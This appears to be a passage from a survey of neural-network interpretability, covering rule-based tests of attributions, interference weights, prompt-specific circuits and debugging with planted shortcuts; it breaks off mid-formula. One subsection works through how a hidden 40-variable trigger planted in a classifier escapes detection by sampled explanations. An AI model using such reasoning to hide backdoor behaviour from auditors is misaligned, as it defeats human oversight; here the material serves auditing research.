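People who read a few explanations often form a general belief about the model without checking it. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, developed a way to test such beliefs. They turn each one into a rule that specifies which words it covers and the range in which those words' attribution scores should fall. They then measure three things on a large number of sentences:

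- *Coverage* is the share of all words to which the rule applies.
- *Validity* is the share of those words whose scores fall within the range.
- *Sharpness* is the chance that the score of a randomly chosen word falls outside the range. It penalizes rules that are valid only because the range is wide.

One study examined a language model trained to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In one sentence, "memorable" had a SHAP score of 0.48, on a scale from −1 to 1, and "for" had a score of −0.02. A reader might conclude that very positive words strongly affect the model's output and that *stop words*, common words such as "the" and "of", have no effect.

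Neither conclusion held when tested. The first, stated as a rule, was that words more positive than "memorable" score at least 0.48, and it was valid for 3.1% of those words. To make it valid for 90%, Zhou and colleagues had to lower the limit to −0.01, which reduced the rule's sharpness from 99.8% to 28.6%. The second rule, that stop words score between −0.05 and 0.05, was valid for 64% of them.

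A reader who looks at more explanations might do better, so Zhou's group simulated readers who had seen 1, 10 or 30 randomly chosen sentences. Some combined the scores they saw with a prior belief, for example that stop words hardly matter. Others ignored such beliefs and used a range that contained the middle 90% of the scores they had seen. This was the average validity of their claims:

| Claim | 1 sentence | 10 sentences | 30 sentences |
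|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words, with a prior belief | 63% | 71% | 66% |
| Positive words, from the scores alone | 45% | 75% | 82% |
| Stop words, with a prior belief | 58% | 56% | 57% |
| Stop words, from the scores alone | 73% | 84% | 86% |

Reading more sentences hardly helped the readers who held on to a belief. The other readers improved, but partly because their claims became vaguer. The sharpness of their claims about positive words fell from 56% to 26%. Claims based on a single sentence were also very unreliable, and their validity often varied by 20 or 30 percentage points from one random choice to another.

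Submodular pick generally made the claims less valid. With ten sentences and no prior belief, the claim about stop words was valid 72% of the time for picked sentences and 84% for random ones. Submodular pick favours variety, so it under-represents common words. The people who compared Ribeiro's two classifiers benefited from variety because they were looking for faults. Someone who wants to know how often a pattern holds would do better with a random sample.

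Zhou and colleagues then spent about three hours writing the best set of rules they could, using 300 sentences. The resulting nine rules together cover every word. On 1,910 other sentences, the rules were valid for 89.4% of words, but a randomly chosen score would fall within their ranges about 75% of the time. The researchers describe the result as a "crude understanding".

The exercise did show that the model responded more predictably to strongly negative adjectives than to positive words. Stop words mattered more than expected, and their scores tended to be positive. This seems to be because SHAP measures a word's effect by removing it, and the model treats the ungrammatical sentence that remains as more negative.

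The rules describe SHAP scores, so they are only as informative about the model as the scores are. Zhou's group suggest that scoring single words may be part of the problem, because such scores cannot represent how words interact. Even so, the method improves on informal reading because it shows how often a claim is wrong.

### When local explanations do add up

The methods so far use approximate explanations of a sample of inputs. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) consider what one could learn from exact explanations of every possible input. They study classifiers whose input variables and output are each 0 or 1, and use two kinds of explanation. A *sufficient reason* for an output is a set of input variables that, held fixed, determines the output whatever values the others take. A *contrastive reason* is a set of input variables whose values can be changed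 to change the output.

A set of input variables is a *global* sufficient reason if it is a sufficient reason for the output on every input, so that knowing the values of those variables is always enough to determine the classifier's output. Bassan and colleagues prove that one can find the smallest such set from local explanations, by listing every contrastive reason for every input and then finding the smallest set that shares at least one variable with each of them.

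Take a classifier with three input variables that computes f = x1 AND x2, so x3 is irrelevant. The smallest contrastive reasons are the same whether x3 is 0 or 1:

| x1 | x2 | Output | Smallest contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | {x1} and {x2} |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | {x2} |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | {x1} |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | {x1, x2} |

The smallest set that meets all of these is {x1, x2}. It is also the smallest global sufficient reason, because x1 and x2 together always determine the output and neither does so alone.

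To prove this, first suppose that a set S contains no variable from some contrastive reason. Changing the variables in that reason can then change the output while S stays fixed, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, suppose that S is not sufficient for some input. Then changing variables outside S can change the output for that input, and those variables form a contrastive reason that contains nothing from S.

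The paper's own example conflicts with another of its theorems, under which a classifier has only one minimal global sufficient reason. The paper lists {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6} as all the contrastive reasons of some classifier and gives {2, 4} as the smallest set that shares an element with each. But {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {2, 6} also share an element with each and are just as small.

The theorems are sound, but these three sets cannot be a complete list. If changing variables 1 and 2 together changes the output, then changing them one at a time must change it at one of the two steps. The variable changed at that step is a contrastive reason on its own for the input just before the step, so a complete list would also contain {1} or {2}. The smallest global sufficient reason is therefore the set of variables that can each change the output on their own for at least one input.

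Local explanations therefore add up if they are exact and complete, but this total contains little information. The functions x1 AND x2, x1 OR x2, and "exactly one of x1 and x2" all have the same smallest global sufficient reason, {x1, x2}. For the loan network, the total would list income and debt ratio but not how the network uses them. For an image classifier, nearly every pixel probably matters in some image, so the total might be almost the whole picture.

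Exact explanations are also hard to compute, and explaining one output can be harder than explaining the whole network. For a neural network with n variables, the number of equally small sufficient reasons for one output can grow roughly as 2ⁿ/√n. Even checking whether one set of variables is sufficient is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Finding the smallest sufficient set may require repeating this check for very many candidates.

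The whole network has only one minimal sufficient set of variables. To find it, one can start with all n variables, go through them in any order, and drop each one if the remaining variables are still sufficient. This takes n checks. Each check is hard, but software for verifying neural networks could in principle do it.

The same holds for finding redundant variables, which no minimal sufficient reason contains. But a variable is *necessary* if every sufficient reason contains it, and this is easier to establish for one output than for every output. For linear models, the smallest sufficient reason is easy to find for one output and hard to find for the whole model. These results concern the worst case and rest on widely believed but unproven assumptions about computation. Still, they are evidence that explaining one output is not always easier than explaining the whole model.

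### What a sample can miss

In practice, people can explain only a sample of inputs. To see what this might miss, suppose that the classifier also has a hidden trigger made up of 40 further variables:

f = (x1 AND x2) OR (t1 AND t2 AND … AND t40)

If all 40 trigger variables are 1, the output is 1 whatever x1 and x2 are. The smallest global sufficient reason therefore contains 42 variables.

Suppose someone draws inputs uniformly at random and finds the smallest contrastive reason for each. The trigger can be involved only if at most two of its variables are 0. Otherwise, changing x1, x2 or both is a smaller way to change the output. Of the 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) settings of the trigger variables, 1 + 40 + 780 = 821 have at most two zeros, so the probability that one explanation reveals the trigger is at most 821/2⁴⁰. The probability that any of a million explanations reveals it is at most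 0.00075. All million explanations would be correct, but together they would suggest that the classifier computes x1 AND x2.

A complete list of contrastive reasons for just one input could reveal the trigger, because setting all the trigger variables to 1 also changes any output of 0. But in a typical input about 20 of those variables are 0, and someone who could only run the classifier would have to find the right combination among 2⁴⁰ possibilities.

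Making the explanations consistent with one another would not solve this problem either. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) describes an algorithm whose local explanations all agree with a single decision tree that approximates the whole model. This consistency is an advantage over LIME, whose explanations of different inputs need not agree. But the tree may be too large to build, so the algorithm computes only the path that the given input would follow.

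The algorithm of Blanc and colleagues must allow a small error to be efficient, because checking that a set of variables is exactly sufficient can require exponentially many runs of the model. A tree that uses only x1 and x2 would be wrong on fewer than one input in a trillion, so explanations based on it would meet any practical error limit but leave out the trigger.

Most unwanted behaviour is probably easier to find than this, but finding none in a sample still doesn't rule it out. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of outputs, the probability that n independent outputs all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. Someone who checks 10,000 outputs and finds no case of the behaviour can therefore be 95% confident only that it occurs in no more than about 0.03% of outputs, or 300 in every million. To lower that limit to one in a million,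 they would need to check 3 million outputs and find no case. Reading that many explanations at 30 seconds each would take 25,000 hours.

Explanations can improve on checking outputs alone if they reveal a fault before it causes an error. A heatmap centred on the source tag is a warning even when the picture does show a horse. Their usefulness then depends on how often they reveal the fault, which may be far more often than it causes a mistake. Clustering can also reduce the reading, although it cannot reveal a behaviour that is absent from the sample.

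The rule of three also assumes that the sample comes from the same distribution as the network's future inputs. That assumption is especially risky because people can plant hidden behaviour in a network and choose a trigger that ordinary inputs almost never contain.

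## Why the parts of single explanations do not combine into a general mechanism

Even if a researcher had an attribution graph for every prompt that a language model will ever receive, they would still have to combine the graphs into one account of how the model works. They could instead look for the general mechanism without any prompts, by reading all the virtual weights that connect the features, since these weights are the same for every prompt. In practice, this gives an enormous list of connections, many of which do nothing useful.

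### Connections that exist only because features overlap

The cause is superposition. Suppose that five features share two dimensions, with their directions 72 degrees apart, like the points of a regular pentagon. Five features in the next layer read along the same directions, and the network only has to pass each feature to its counterpart. The virtual weight between two features is then the cosine of the angle between their directions, so each feature has a weight of 1 to its counterpart, 0.31 to each of two neighbours and −0.81 to each of the other two. Of the 25 virtual weights, the task requires only the 5 between counterparts. The other 20 are interference weights, which exist because overlapping features cannot have separate connections.

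If a prompt activates just one of the first five features, at strength 1, and a feature in the next layer needs an input of at least 0.5 to become active, then only the counterpart becomes active. It receives 1, while the neighbours receive 0.31 and the other two receive −0.81. The attribution graph for this prompt therefore has a single edge, the correct one. As long as the features are active one at a time, the same is true of every prompt, and 20 of the 25 links between the layers never matter. But someone who reads the weights without a prompt sees all 25 links.

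Ameisen and colleagues found that the virtual weights of their transcoders were often harder to interpret than the attribution graphs. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which form hundreds of trillions of pairs. Many of the connected pairs were never active together in millions of tokens.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied the problem at Anthropic in small networks whose ideal connections they knew. They write that avoiding interference weights was their "primary motivation for studying attribution graphs". Their simplest network squeezes 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tries to recover them:

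x′ = ReLU( WᵀW x + b )

Here x lists the features' strengths, W is the matrix that compresses them, and b is an adjustment learned in training. The 10,000 entries of WᵀW are the virtual weights. Ideally, the 100 that connect a feature to itself would be 1 and the rest 0. When the researchers trained the network twice from different random starting points, the 100 useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

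Ignoring small weights could remove most of the interference in this network. The researchers therefore built a harder case, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and outputs that each depend on several inputs. Useful weights and interference weights then overlapped in size, as they seem to in real models. Two connections can also share a single weight. For example, if two features lie in opposite directions along one line and the network has to double both, one weight of 2 doubles them both. Olah's group call the work very preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in all of it.

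### Correcting for features that are never active together

Ameisen's group had tried to filter out interference by using data on which features are active together. For a source feature i and a target feature j with virtual weight V, one version of their correction is

V × E[aᵢ aⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the two activations and E is an average over a large body of text. Suppose that j is active at strength 1 on 50 tokens, and i is active at strength 1 on 40 of those 50. The correction multiplies their virtual weight by 40/50, or 0.8. If i is never active at the same time as j, it multiplies the weight by 0, however large the weight is.

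The correction fails for inhibition. Suppose i has a virtual weight of −3 to j and switches j off whenever i is active. The two features are then never active together, so the corrected weight is 0, the same as for a connection that does nothing, even though this one controls when j is active. If i weakens j without switching it off, the corrected weight is not zero, but it still understates the connection's influence.

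The virtual weights depend only on the network, but the corrected weights also depend on the text used to compute the averages, so they describe the network on one input distribution.

### Interference in a trained language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured how much interference a trained language model has, which a toy network built to have interference can't show. Their model was a transformer with one attention layer, one MLP layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, kept the transcoder's error as a separate term, and wrote out every connection among tokens, positions, features and logits, which gave about 331 million virtual weights.

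The number grows so much because all of these connections pass through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions. For example, the matrices at the two ends of the network contain about 2.1 million numbers, but writing them out as direct links from each token or position to each logit gives 5,120 × 4,096, or about 21 million, virtual weights. The network cannot set all of these independently, so getting some right makes others wrong.

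One of the wrong weights affects the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model completes correctly by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes the prediction, the prediction gets worse. The model still predicts "E" because other parts of the network outweigh the error. The network's three paths to the output favour " Mrs", "ely" and "ATION", but only "E" scores fairly high on all three.

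Turner's group scored the weights in two ways. A weight's *helpfulness* is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove it, and a harmful weight has a negative score. This is close to what one wants to know, but it takes too much computation to measure for every weight. Its *effectiveness* estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to a logit, this is

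½ w² × E[ s² p (1 − p) ]

where s is the source's activation and p is the probability that the model gives to the token in question. A large weight therefore has little effect if it points to a token that the model already considers nearly impossible. With s = 1, a weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores 0.0002, while a weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.026, about 130 times as much.

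Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moves "utions" far down the list and puts "E" second, after "T". A feature for Chinese text doesn't need sorting, because its largest weights already point to plausible tokens. For a feature that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, harmful weights remain mixed with helpful ones near the top even after sorting. Across the whole model, though, the most effective weights are overwhelmingly helpful.

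The researchers also found the kind of inhibition that the earlier correction misses. One feature is active at line breaks in certain blocks of computer code. It receives similar input through attention at line breaks and at other whitespace, but strong negative weights from the other whitespace tokens keep it mostly inactive at those tokens. To account for such weights, the researchers calculated whether the feature would have been active without them.

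Turner's group then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% of them raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. For comparison, this model's loss is 3.38 nats, and guessing at random among all tokens gives 8.32. So a large majority of the virtual weights hardly matter on ordinary text. But the remaining 15% still number about 50 million, 17 times as many as the model's own parameters. When the researchers kept only 1%, roughly the number of parameters, the model became much worse.

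A better way of scoring weights would probably make little difference. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, just under half were helpful on average. Preserving 99% of their combined benefit would require keeping about 13.6% of the weights, or 45 million in the whole model. Preserving 90% would require about 2.4%, or 8 million, which is still nearly three times the number of parameters. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could do more or less damage than that sum.

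The study is good evidence that interference weights exist in trained language models. The link from "IN" to "utions" runs directly from a token to a logit, so a badly chosen set of features cannot explain it. The study also shows that removing interference doesn't by itself make the rest short enough to read.

It is still unclear how serious the problem is in large models. They have far more dimensions, but they probably also represent far more features, and connections across many layers can combine in many more ways. Turner and colleagues say that their scores do not scale well to frontier models. They suspect that the model they studied is hard to read because they described it in terms of the wrong parts, and suggest that grouping tokens by language or part of speech might leave far fewer connections. This is plausible, but nobody has yet found such a set of parts. Turner and colleagues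 also expect interference between the pieces in parameter decompositions, such as Goodfire's.

Covering fewer inputs avoids much of the problem. When Ameisen's group considered only the features used in addition, they could interpret most of the connections among them. But discarding a connection because it never matters on certain inputs is safe only for those inputs. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples. If the hypothesis is right, connections that are useless on ordinary text can still affect the output when someone designs an input to exploit them.

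### Circuits that change with the prompt

Another approach is to find a circuit for each prompt and then merge the circuits. Wu and Barez's circuits for variants of one sentence had few edges in common, which suggests that merging will be difficult. Either the network handles each prompt in its own way, so there is no single mechanism to find, or it handles them all in the same way and the differences come from the method of finding circuits.

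Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, give evidence for different mechanisms. Their method, ACC++, runs the original network once and works out why each important attention head attended where it did. A head's attention score for two tokens is

xᵀ Ω y

where x and y are the residual streams at the two tokens and Ω is a matrix made from the head's weights. One can break Ω down into separate pairs of directions. What one earlier component writes along one of these directions is a possible *signal* to the head. ACC++ removes the signals with the largest estimated effect, one after another, until the attention falls below a threshold. It then repeats the process for the attention heads that sent those signals, and so on back through the network.

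The researchers applied this to "Mary and John" sentences in 15 wordings, with the names in either order. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two clear clusters, one for each order of the names. In Pythia-160M, another small open model, they formed many smaller clusters, mostly by wording. The same task can therefore divide differently in different models, and nobody could have predicted the divisions from the task alone.

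The two clusters in GPT-2 Small often use the same components for different purposes. In both clusters, one attention head near the end of the network copies the right name to the output. After "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the head selects "Kelly" using a signal that seems to mean "second item in a parallel pair". That signal would not help with "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", because the right name, "Justin", comes first, so the head uses more general signals about repetition and sentence structure. Describing the head as copying the name would be correct for both sentences but would omit how it selects the name.

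Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions in a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. The languages shared many components, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language.

These descriptions of the signals are less certain than the clusters. A language model wrote them, and another judged whether they fitted. In the paper's own test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small had a description that fitted better than chance, but only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to send a signal.

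In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should be slower to infer different mechanisms from different circuits. They used a task with a single rule. After a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model must answer D. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands from low to very high and a fifth condition that mixed them. They found each circuit by removing edges that hardly affected the output. Three runs for each condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

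The circuits did differ between bands. In four of the five models, those for rarer words were larger, and in all five, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands. This looked like evidence that the models process rare and common words differently. But several tests pointed the other way:

- The researchers started with the edges that all five conditions shared and added those found in only one band. This raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on the band the edges came from.
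- They replaced the model's internal state on a sequence of rare words with its state on a sequence of common words, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time, as often as when both sequences came from the same band.
- They repeated the search within a single band. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits, yet the circuits worked about equally well on one another's data.

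They also checked that their methods could detect different mechanisms if there were any. They trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to recall a memorized answer, depending on the prompt's first token. A separate test confirmed that these two rules relied on different parts of the network. This time, the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

Redundancy can explain how one mechanism produces many circuits. Suppose a network has two routes to an answer and either alone is enough. A method that removes unnecessary edges will delete one route, because the other still works, and a tiny difference between inputs can determine which one it deletes. The circuits found for two similar inputs may then have little in common even though the network processed both inputs the same way.

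This also affects how one should merge circuits. Keeping only the edges common to all of them can lose most of the accuracy. For the largest model in the copying task, the edges common to all five conditions achieved only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while the edges that appeared in at least three of the five recovered almost all of it. So circuits can combine quite well when the task has one simple rule, but one has to allow for redundancy and know that the rule is the same throughout.

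### Where the two accounts conflict

Franco and colleagues conclude that different circuits reflect different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues object that Franco's group never tested whether a circuit from one cluster works on prompts from another. This is a serious omission. Clear clusters do not replace that test, because the differences between frequency bands were also systematic and turned out not to matter.

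But the transfer test would not settle the question either. In Bayat Makou's experiments, keeping an edge means keeping everything that one component sends to another. If GPT-2 Small sends different signals along the same edges for the two orders of names, a circuit from one order might work well on the other even though the mechanisms differ. The researchers acknowledge that they did not look for specialization at the level of features within a component or positions in the text. They also treat the finding about the name-copying head in one place as another case of different structures with the same function, and in another as evidence that shared components can carry out different computations.

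The second interpretation seems better, and it makes the two papers largely compatible. Changing how common the words are does not affect the copying rule, but changing the order of the names changes which clues identify the right one. A network could therefore plausibly use one mechanism in the first case and two in the second. Someone could test this by putting the signals that ACC++ finds for one order into the network while it processes the other, and checking whether it still gives the right name. A failure would be much stronger evidence for two mechanisms than the clusters are.

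Until someone runs such tests, a list of the parts used on each prompt is an unreliable guide to the number of mechanisms, because the lists may differ when the mechanism is the same or match when the mechanisms are different.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

Even on a single task, the standard tests may not pick out one mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

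They first looked for circuits that could do the task with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value always matched the neuron's activation. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, and more than 45,000 in total.

Next they worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They chose two ways of computing XOR:

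- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two algorithms always give the same answer but reach it through different intermediate steps. If both inputs are 1, for example, the first algorithm computes "A or B" as true and then overrides it, while both intermediate steps in the second are false. To test whether the network used a given algorithm, the researchers changed the value of an intermediate step, made the matching change to the network's activations and compared the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and between them they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

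Predicting the results of interventions is a stricter test than most explanations of language models have faced. Interventions such as swapping Texas for California in Haiku can therefore rule out many explanations, but they don't show that the remaining explanation is the only one that fits.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. A language model performs many tasks with the same weights, so its mechanisms may be more constrained than those of a network that only computes XOR. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large models, but say that anyone who believes they don't should show why.

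The counts also overstate the disagreement. Méloux's group treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network with redundant routes could contain both copies, in which case both explanations would be true. The two different algorithms for XOR are harder to reconcile, because they give different meanings to what the same neurons do.

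Explanations that each pass their own tests can therefore still be wrong when combined. One researcher might explain why the network outputs 1 when A is 1 and B is 0 by saying that it detects "A and not B". Another might explain why it outputs 0 when both are 1 by saying that it detects "A and B" and overrides the first result. Each explanation fits the output it explains, but together they mix steps from two different algorithms, and testing each one separately would not reveal this.

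Méloux and colleagues take seriously the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be the only correct one if it does what people want from it, such as predicting the network's behaviour or showing how to change it. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who can make a model less malicious by suppressing a feature may not need to know whether another description would have worked as well.

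The reply is convincing when people can test the explanation on the cases they care about, but weaker when they want a general mechanism to predict untested cases. The two formulations of mechanics are mathematically equivalent, so they will also give the same prediction for the next experiment. Two explanations of a network that have only passed the same tests may give different predictions for a new case.

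## What debugging requires

An explanation could help with debugging even if it isn't the only correct one. Debugging has four steps: noticing that a network has a fault, finding the cause, changing the network, and checking that the fault is gone and nothing else has broken. A local explanation can be enough for one step but nearly useless for the next.

An engineer might have to approve a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays without knowing that it relies on a tag that one hospital puts on its images. The tag is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) points out that test images often contain the same shortcut, so high accuracy can hide the fault. The engineer might hope that explanations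 would reveal it.

### Planting faults on purpose

Researchers can test this hope by planting a fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned to rely on the backgrounds and sorted 97% of them correctly even with no animal in them. Heatmaps from 15 attribution methods mostly showed this reliance. Their average similarity to a reference map based on the background alone ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0.

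The heatmaps barely revealed other faults. The researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, then compared heatmaps for a mislabelled image with those from a network that had learned the image's correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the heatmaps would probably not help anyone find the bad labels. The researchers also reset the weights in a network's upper layers to random values. Several methods still produced much the same heatmaps, so those heatmaps could not have depended on what the upper layers had learned.

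Next, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company selling animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the network's predicted breeds, and heatmaps from one of three methods, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. For the three methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound network and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on a shortcut, but some people still recommended the faulty network. They rejected networks with wrong labels or reset weights more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely less on the predictions in a task they know nothing about.

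### Confirming a suspicion and finding a surprise

The heatmaps of birds and dogs all came from images that contained the shortcut, but someone who doesn't know about a shortcut may not think to look at such images. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore treated known and unknown shortcuts separately. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. To check whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of these images moved into the signal's class, and as sound if fewer than 10% did.

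These are the average similarities for the tag, across four attribution methods:

| Heatmaps compared | What a high score means | Hand X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, with a map of the tag alone | The heatmap reveals the known fault | 0.65–0.81 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Sound network on tagged images, with a map of the tag alone | The heatmap raises a false alarm | 0.46–0.61 | 0.73–0.81 |
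| Faulty and sound networks, both on untagged images | The fault stays hidden | 0.35–0.75 | 0.39–0.64 |

The heatmaps can confirm a suspicion that a network relies on a visible tag, but they also make sound networks look faulty. For the dog photographs, they highlighted the tag about as strongly whether or not the network relied on it. When the shortcut was a blurred background, the methods worked poorly even though the researchers knew what to look for.

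Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last row that heatmaps of untagged images would not alert anyone to the fault. The scores support this less clearly than the researchers suggest, because a score below 0.4 means only weak similarity on their own scale. But heatmaps from two networks without the fault might differ just as much, and the engineer has only one network. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. Its test also compares networks with and without the shortcut, so it doesn't show that the engineer would notice a shortcut without a clean copy to compare against.

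The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a network for use. Without explanations, the median rating for a faulty network was 4 out of 5, even among people who had been warned about possible shortcuts. Among people who had not been warned, each of the three kinds of explanation lowered the median to 3, which suggests that they had more doubts about the network but did not reject it.

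Only the group that had received the warning and used *concept activation* clearly rejected the faulty network, with a median of 2. Concept activation measures how much a concept chosen in advance, such as the tag, affects a network's output for a class. So the explanation that worked best covered a whole class of outputs, and it worked only for people who already knew what to suspect.

### False alarms in newer tests

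*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test for false alarms with a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. Some networks were trained with the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, some with it on half of each, and some without it. The first group learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Their chance of scoring a random dog above a random cat fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark was equally common on both.

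All five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whether the network had learned to use the watermark as a clue or had been trained on images where it appeared equally often on cats and dogs. The watermark's presence in the image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while the difference in training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detecting filter, which doesn't use the network at all, produced similar maps.

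Some of these heatmaps may be less wrong than they seem. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on watermarked photographs, so the watermark probably affected their outputs. The networks trained with the watermark on half of each class are better evidence of false alarms, since their performance hardly changed when the watermark became more or less frequent.

Clark and colleagues question the famous case in which heatmaps revealed that a classifier recognized horses by a source tag. A tag with sharp edges might have stood out in the heatmap even if the classifier ignored it. But Lapuschkin's group used the heatmap only to form a suspicion, which they confirmed by removing the tag from horse photographs and pasting it onto a car. Both changes altered the classifier's answers.

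Averaging over many images may work better. *Hide and Seek* (2026) added a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of each class's training images and trained a separate classifier at each of 11 levels. It used an accuracy gap to measure how much each classifier relied on the block, and the method's average scores correlated with that gap at 0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on another. This partly answers the concern about false alarms, but tracking a known shortcut across 11 classifiers doesn't show that one heatmap can expose an unknown shortcut in a single classifier. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) also criticises most work on shortcuts for going image by image. It ranks regions by importance and tests whether the rankings differ between models across a whole dataset.

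### When the cause is missing from the input

The cause of a wrong answer may not be in the input. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network trained on images of sheep and another class, with an artificial patch added to the training data as a shortcut. The researchers applied Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, to a misclassified test image. The heatmap could not show the patch because the test image didn't contain one. To find the cause, they had to trace the error to the training images that had influenced it, and then to the parts of those images that mattered.

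Mislabelled training data raises the same problem. Even a perfect account of how the network processed one image would not identify which training labels were wrong, so it may be of little help to an engineer who needs to find the examples that caused the fault.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

For language models, researchers can trace an output to parts of the network and then try to change those parts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the first step helps with the second. They used *causal tracing*, which works as follows:

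1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations. In this example it gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Keep the noise, but restore the original activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" is the tracing effect.

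Layers with a large effect seem to carry the fact. The researchers traced 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They then used ROME, a method that edits the weights of one MLP layer, to make the model give a false answer instead. They scored each edit by

(new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

where both are probabilities of the false answer. An edit that raised it from 0.2 to 0.8 would score 0.75.

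Editing did not work better in the layers where tracing had found the fact. At layer 6, the usual place to edit this model, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other kinds of edits, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The largest gains came from an artificial task that used the same noisy input as tracing.

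They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. If so, tracing shows where the model carries a fact, but not necessarily where a change can take effect. Averages over many facts were more useful for choosing where to edit. They had led earlier researchers to the early and middle layers, where editing works well for most facts. Tracing the particular fact added almost nothing to that choice. The tests covered short factual prompts and two fairly small models, and the results may not carry over to other kinds of knowledge.

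### Parts that serve many tasks

A change can also reach too far. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and exam questions, in five open models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected for at least half of its prompts. They set these parts' activations to zero and calculated, for each task,

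specificity gap = (accuracy lost without the task's own circuit) − (average accuracy lost without another task's circuit)

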